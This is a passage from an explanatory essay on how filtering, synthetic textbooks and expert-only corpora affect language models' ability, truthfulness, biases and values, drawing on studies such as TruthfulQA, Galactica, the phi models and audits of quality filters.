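Loose filters can win even without repetition. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, never using a document twice. For small training runs of about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, keeping only 3% worked best. At 10²³ operations, their predictions favoured keeping 30%. They fitted the best percentage to keep, F, to the amount of computation, C:

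F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

Sixteen times as much computation therefore doubles the share of data worth keeping, probably because a larger model can learn from variety that a smaller one can't use. But the doubling assumes that developers enlarge the model and the training run together. When the researchers kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the share worth keeping grew much more slowly. That matters because many developers train fairly small models for a very long time.

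Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and argue that with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then trained models of several sizes on the sample and each version, with as many passes as seemed useful. Most of the filters improved the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions, even though a filter for English would have removed 72% of the sample.

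With enough training, models trained on raw web text predicted general web text better than models trained on filtered text did. The same was true for educational text, both the pages in FineWeb-Edu and a machine-written set.

The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, arguably too few to train a model. When Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million filtered tokens, training on the unfiltered sample still gave better results. They also found that adding documents with randomly shuffled words harmed small models but eventually helped a model with 330 million parameters. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same document, which might help a model connect the two.

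These results give few developers reason to stop filtering for now. The larger the pool of text, the more computation it took for the unfiltered version to give better results. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive would start to outperform training on a moderately filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. The estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and the experiments included no post-training.

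### Removing mistakes

The case for expert text may be stronger when the alternative is false rather than badly written. Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital. In a simplified version of their analysis, a share P of the relevant text gives the right answer. A filter keeps a share t of the correct text and a share f of the incorrect text. Afterwards, the correct share is

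P × t / (P × t + (1 − P) × f)

If 90% of the text is correct, and a filter keeps 20% of the correct text and 5% of the incorrect text, the correct share rises to 97%. A filter that keeps only 1% of the correct text and 2% of the incorrect text lowers it to 82%. However strict a filter is, it raises the correct share only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the incorrect text than of the correct text.

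An expert-only corpus should have a low f, at least on subjects where experts are reliable. It would also have a low t, since most correct statements on the web come from non-experts. The formula doesn't account for this loss because it includes only proportions. A corpus could be 99% correct and still have too little about plumbing to teach a model how to fix a tap.

The possible gain depends on how often the web is wrong. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to MMLU questions and used GPT-5 mini to classify whether they supported or contradicted the right answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. But these searches relied on rare keywords, and people who write about obscure astronomical terms probably understand them. The web may be much less reliable on diets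 or back pain.

### Textbooks written by a model

A developer who runs out of good text can have another model write more. Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft tried this in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) with phi-1, a programming model. It had 1.3 billion parameters and a training corpus of about 7 billion tokens. About 6 billion of those tokens were code from the web, selected by a classifier trained on GPT-4's judgments of educational value. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest as textbooks and exercises. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the HumanEval programming problems on its first attempt, better than most open models at the time, including some ten times its size.

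Critics suspected that phi-1 was good mainly at HumanEval, a coding test. Its training exercises were short Python functions with written descriptions, the same format as the test, and training on them had raised its score from 29% to 51%. The researchers responded by removing over 40% of the exercises, those most similar to test problems, and training again. The new model still outscored a much larger one. Copied test problems are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for phi-1's score, but the remaining exercises still trained the model on the test's format.

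The argument continued when phi-1.5 extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. Schaeffer's *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023), in which a model with a million parameters gets perfect scores by training on the tests, is a parody and not evidence about phi. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Phi models consistently did worse on the new problems than on the old ones. Phi-3's benchmark scores therefore exaggerated its ability, but it still solved most of the new problems.

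Phi-3 also did well in the comparison by Li and colleagues, where the version with 7 billion parameters scored 57.9 across all 53 tests, against 46.3 for Llama 3 8B. However, the tests were already public, so the result doesn't show whether synthetic textbooks had prepared the model for familiar kinds of questions.

Later phi models relied on much more than textbooks. The smallest Phi-3 model was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of synthetic text and heavily filtered web pages. Microsoft left out facts such as the result of a particular football match to save the small model's capacity for reasoning, and the model was correspondingly weak at trivia. For Phi-4, released in December 2024, about 40% of the training text was synthetic. It did well on a mathematics contest held after Microsoft had collected its training data, which is good evidence against the earlier suspicions. But Microsoft also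 found that training on synthetic text alone harmed a model's general knowledge, so it kept web text in the training data.

Such text can be called a textbook even when experts had little to do with it. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a German model with 2.7 billion parameters, and includes the prompts its developers gave a language model to rewrite web pages. One prompt asks for the first chapter of a textbook for specialists and researchers, with critical analysis of current research. Another asks for a chapter that a ten-year-old could understand. The prompt for specialists also tells the model to write the chapter without comment even if the web page is nonsense.

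If the original page doesn't discuss current research, the model rewriting it has to supply that from its own training or make it up. The result could read like expert writing but be as unreliable as Galactica's citations. Rewriting could still be useful, because a clear explanation of a messy but accurate page could be easier to learn from. But this risk makes synthetic textbooks a poor test of what real expert text would do.

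### Can a model exceed the experts it imitates?

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, even though GPT-4o had generated much of Phi-4's synthetic training text. Training only on expert text might likewise produce a model that outperforms the experts who wrote it.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied this with chess, where a player's strength is easy to measure. They trained each network to predict the next move in human games, using only games by players rated up to a set limit. Networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 could play at about 1,500, but a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't play better than those players.

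The improvement came from how the researchers chose moves. A language model normally samples each option with the probability it has learned. A setting called temperature, T, changes a probability p to

p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

Lower temperatures favour the most likely option. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and 15% choose each of four different blunders, a model that imitates them plays the best move 40% of the time at T = 1 and 93% of the time at T = 0.25. The model blunders less often than the players because their mistakes are split among several moves, each less likely than the best one.

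If the other 60% all make the same mistake, lowering the temperature to 0.25 instead reduces how often the model plays the best move, to only 16% of the time. Low temperature helps only if the best move is the most common one and players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues think the network trained on the strongest players didn't surpass them because those players' mistakes didn't vary enough.

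Experts often learn from the same books, so an expert-only corpus can contain errors that many of them share. Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but the usual cause is a bacterium. A model trained on medical journals from 1975 would give the wrong explanation, and a low sampling temperature would make it do so more consistently.

A model could also combine the knowledge of experts in different fields. No chemist has read all of medicine, and a model trained on both subjects might solve a problem that requires some knowledge of each. The chess experiment doesn't test this, since every player was trying to do the same thing. A model would probably need feedback from outside its corpus, such as an experiment or a program that checks proofs, to correct an error that a whole field shares.

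## Whose voice and values would an expert-only corpus keep?

Experts repeat fewer popular myths than the general public, seldom insult their readers, and are supposed to give reasons for their claims. A model trained only on their writing might therefore be more truthful and polite, and argue more carefully. There is much less evidence about these traits than about ability, and most of the direct evidence comes from Galactica. Meta's researchers tested the model for myths, stereotypes and abusive language, but not for moral choices or political opinions.

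### Popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) measured how often models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions were meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of the questions truthfully. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% truthfully.

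The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models are better at predicting web text, including the superstitions in it. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

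The test was somewhat biased against GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues produced 437 of the questions by trying out candidates on that model and discarding those it consistently got right. But larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, so odd wording probably isn't the main cause. The scoring also favored evasive models, since "No comment" counted as truthful. The best model gave an answer that was both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person.

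Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would help more than making them larger. Later results mostly support this. Models trained on human feedback or given a search tool soon did better, though still far worse than people. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test but improved a lot after post-training with human feedback. The 2021 scores are therefore weak evidence about current assistants.

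Changing the corpus can improve scores on the test. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported that their largest model scored 26% on a multiple-choice version, against 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM. Galactica's score also rose with model size instead of falling. But 26% is still very low, and they concluded that bad data alone doesn't explain why models struggle with these questions.

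The corpus may still be part of the explanation, because scientific papers leave out many corrections along with the myths. For example, few physicists have published on whether broken mirrors bring bad luck. An expert-only corpus with plenty of public-health leaflets and beginners' textbooks might do better than Galactica's, but nobody has tested this.

### Stereotypes and abuse

Taylor and colleagues also tested Galactica on 1,508 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair more stereotyped than the other. The table shows how often each model gave the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50%.

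| Type of stereotype | GPT-3 | OPT | Galactica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Race | 64.7% | 68.6% | 59.9% |
| Religion | 73.3% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| Age | 64.4% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 76.2% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| All nine types | 67.2% | 69.5% | 60.5% |

Galactica also produced much less toxic text than the other models when continuing 5,000 opening lines from *RealToxicityPrompts*, even when the opening was toxic. But this result is for one model, and the comparison wasn't controlled, because the models differed in much more than their training text. Taylor and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the papers in Galactica's training data from that of its practice questions.

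The scores for age and sexual orientation are a reason for caution. Expert prose contains few slurs, but it can express prejudice politely. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and an archive of medical journals would include many papers that assumed it was one. It is not known whether such papers affected Galactica's score for sexual orientation.

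Ordinary quality filters don't provide the same benefit. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that they leave most toxic text in the corpus. Nobody seems to have measured whether training on papers makes a model argue more carefully. Galactica's invented references suggest that a model can learn the look of scholarship without learning to check what it writes.

### Whose writing gets a high score

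One argument against an expert-only corpus is that it would leave some people out. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, which scores a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, then compared each school's average score with census data about its area.

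Schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher, and so did larger schools. Each effect was modest when the researchers held the others constant. Doubling local house prices raised the score by 1 percentage point, as did 17 points more adults with degrees or 14 points more of the population living in urban areas. But the effects add up. Take one school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and another in a fully rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. The predicted gap is

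0.069 × 1 + 0.059 × 0.4 + 0.010 × log₂(8) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. These and the other school characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the comparison didn't control for what the students wrote about. Subject made a large difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined adult authors on a much larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted what the owners said about their work, interests and location. They then scored another page from each site with ten common filters, six for quality and four for whether the text was in English.

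They then simulated keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages, or removing only the bottom tenth. With a filter like GPT-3's, 38% of news correspondents' pages and 34% of historians' were in the top tenth, while 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' were in the bottom tenth. A filter based on Wikipedia alone put about 20% of dental assistants' pages in the bottom tenth, and about the same share of pages by women who called themselves "momma". Across all the quality classifiers, pages by people in less prestigious jobs tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

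Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Individuals scored higher than organisations, though Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores, though several filters scored pages from Asia low. One English-language filter removed 13% of pages by self-described laureates, compared with about 5% of pages overall, perhaps partly because some of the laureates' pages were in more than one language.

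### Newer audits

FineWeb-Edu, the educational corpus that Penedo and colleagues built, is closer to what developers use now. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their classifier found it in 0.03% of FineWeb documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, about a thirtieth of the rate. In a separate test, 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

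The absolute figures are rough. When native speakers read samples that the classifier had flagged in another corpus, C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. They judged that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 that did have such features were probably not written by native speakers. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. A model could learn much of what it knows about the dialect from people who don't speak it. An expert-only corpus would probably replace the advertisements with linguistics papers, which are more accurate but also mostly describe the speakers from outside.

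Filters for harmful text raise a similar problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. The word list used to filter C4 flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text. The figure for ordinary web text could be quite different, because only two people judged the sentences and the sample deliberately included many on which the filters disagreed.

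These audits measured which text the filters remove but didn't train models on the rest, so the effect on a model's values is an inference. The experiments with partisan and state-scripted news make that inference seem reasonable, but nobody knows how large the effect would be.

### Who counts as an expert?

A filter that rewards resemblance to Wikipedia doesn't identify experts, so a developer who wanted experts would have to choose them some other way. Gururangan and colleagues compared their filter's scores with three kinds of human judgment. Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable scored about the same as articles from outlets they rated unreliable. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the filter's scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12) but depended heavily on which question the essay answered. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan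 fiction.

Experts are fairly easy to identify in chemistry, because university degrees, peer-reviewed journals and standard reference works mostly point to the same people. A developer could rely on any of the three and end up with much the same corpus. When two chemists disagree about whether a reaction works, other laboratories can try it.

People don't agree on who should certify experts in ethics. Philosophers have doctorates and journals, but so do theologians, and many people would rather take moral advice from a judge, a rabbi or a hospice nurse. Certifying only philosophers would still leave major disagreements. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, philosophers divided fairly evenly among theories that judge an action by its results, by duties, and by the character it expresses.

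A model trained on the writing of all these people would also give more weight to those who write more. Suppose doctors have written 8 million words on assisted dying, lawyers 1.5 million and theologians half a million. The model would probably answer most often as a doctor would, though nobody had decided that doctors are the best judges.

The developer also has to decide how to treat dissenters, either by keeping everything that qualified people publish or by keeping only what most of them accept. The majority rule would have removed the early papers that blamed a bacterium for stomach ulcers. Chemists and doctors can correct a mistake like this with experiments. In ethics, the majority rule would leave almost nothing on disputed questions and would make today's majority view hard to challenge.

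Past experts have been badly wrong about values as well as facts. In the early twentieth century, prominent biologists and statisticians supported eugenics, and many textbooks taught it. G. K. Chesterton, a journalist and novelist with no scientific training, wrote a well-known attack on it, *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922). A corpus limited to recognised authorities on heredity would keep the textbooks and drop Chesterton. Removing old texts would exclude the eugenicists, but relying on the remaining texts would assume that current experts aren't making a comparable mistake.

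Chemists' writing also contains value judgments, so the contrast between the two fields isn't absolute. A chemist can measure how much lead enters the air from petrol, but not how much harm to children is acceptable in exchange for a smoother engine. For decades, the companies that made leaded petrol funded its best-known scientific defender, Robert Kehoe.

### What experts don't write down

Experts chat, complain and ask for help like everyone else, but not usually in their publications. Existing filters already favor impersonal writing. In the school newspapers, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an opinion piece's score by 5 points.

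In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on one kind of web page each to test what different genres contribute. Models trained on narrative or on opinion writing, such as reviews, blogs and sermons, did well on questions about social situations. The narrative model barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. Adding opinion writing to a mixture of instructions and descriptions clearly improved the average score, which suggests that a corpus of only reference works would miss something useful.

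Adding forum discussions and speech lowered the average test score. But none of the tests involved holding a conversation, so Myntti and colleagues couldn't have detected the most obvious benefit of such text. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a practical compromise: a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% from a corpus with more conversational writing.

Post-training could fill some of the gaps better than others. None of the entries below is a measurement on an expert-only model.

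| Missing from expert prose | Could post-training supply it? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | Probably, since talkie learned to converse after training only on publications | Inferred |
| Vague or confused requests for help | Probably, if the practice conversations come from real users | Inferred |
| Household and practical know-how | Only with a lot of text, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models relearned missing facts slowly | Inferred |
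| Insults and quarrels | It could teach politeness, but the model might recognise abuse less well | Inferred |
| First-person accounts of illness, poverty or raising children | Perhaps a little, because few practice conversations contain them | Unknown |

An expert-only corpus would contain few first-person accounts, and this may be the gap that matters most for a model's values. A medical paper reports how many patients stopped taking a drug, while a patient on a forum explains that the drug made her too tired to play with her son. Some expert genres, including oral histories, court testimony and interview studies, do quote people describing their own experiences. A developer could give these genres extra weight, but it is unknown whether this would make the model more considerate.

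If a chatbot trained on the whole web writes the post-training conversations, the opinions and habits that the developer excluded can return through its answers, as modern habits did with talkie. A developer could avoid this by using transcripts of real consultations in which doctors, lawyers or teachers answer questions from the public, but most of these are confidential.
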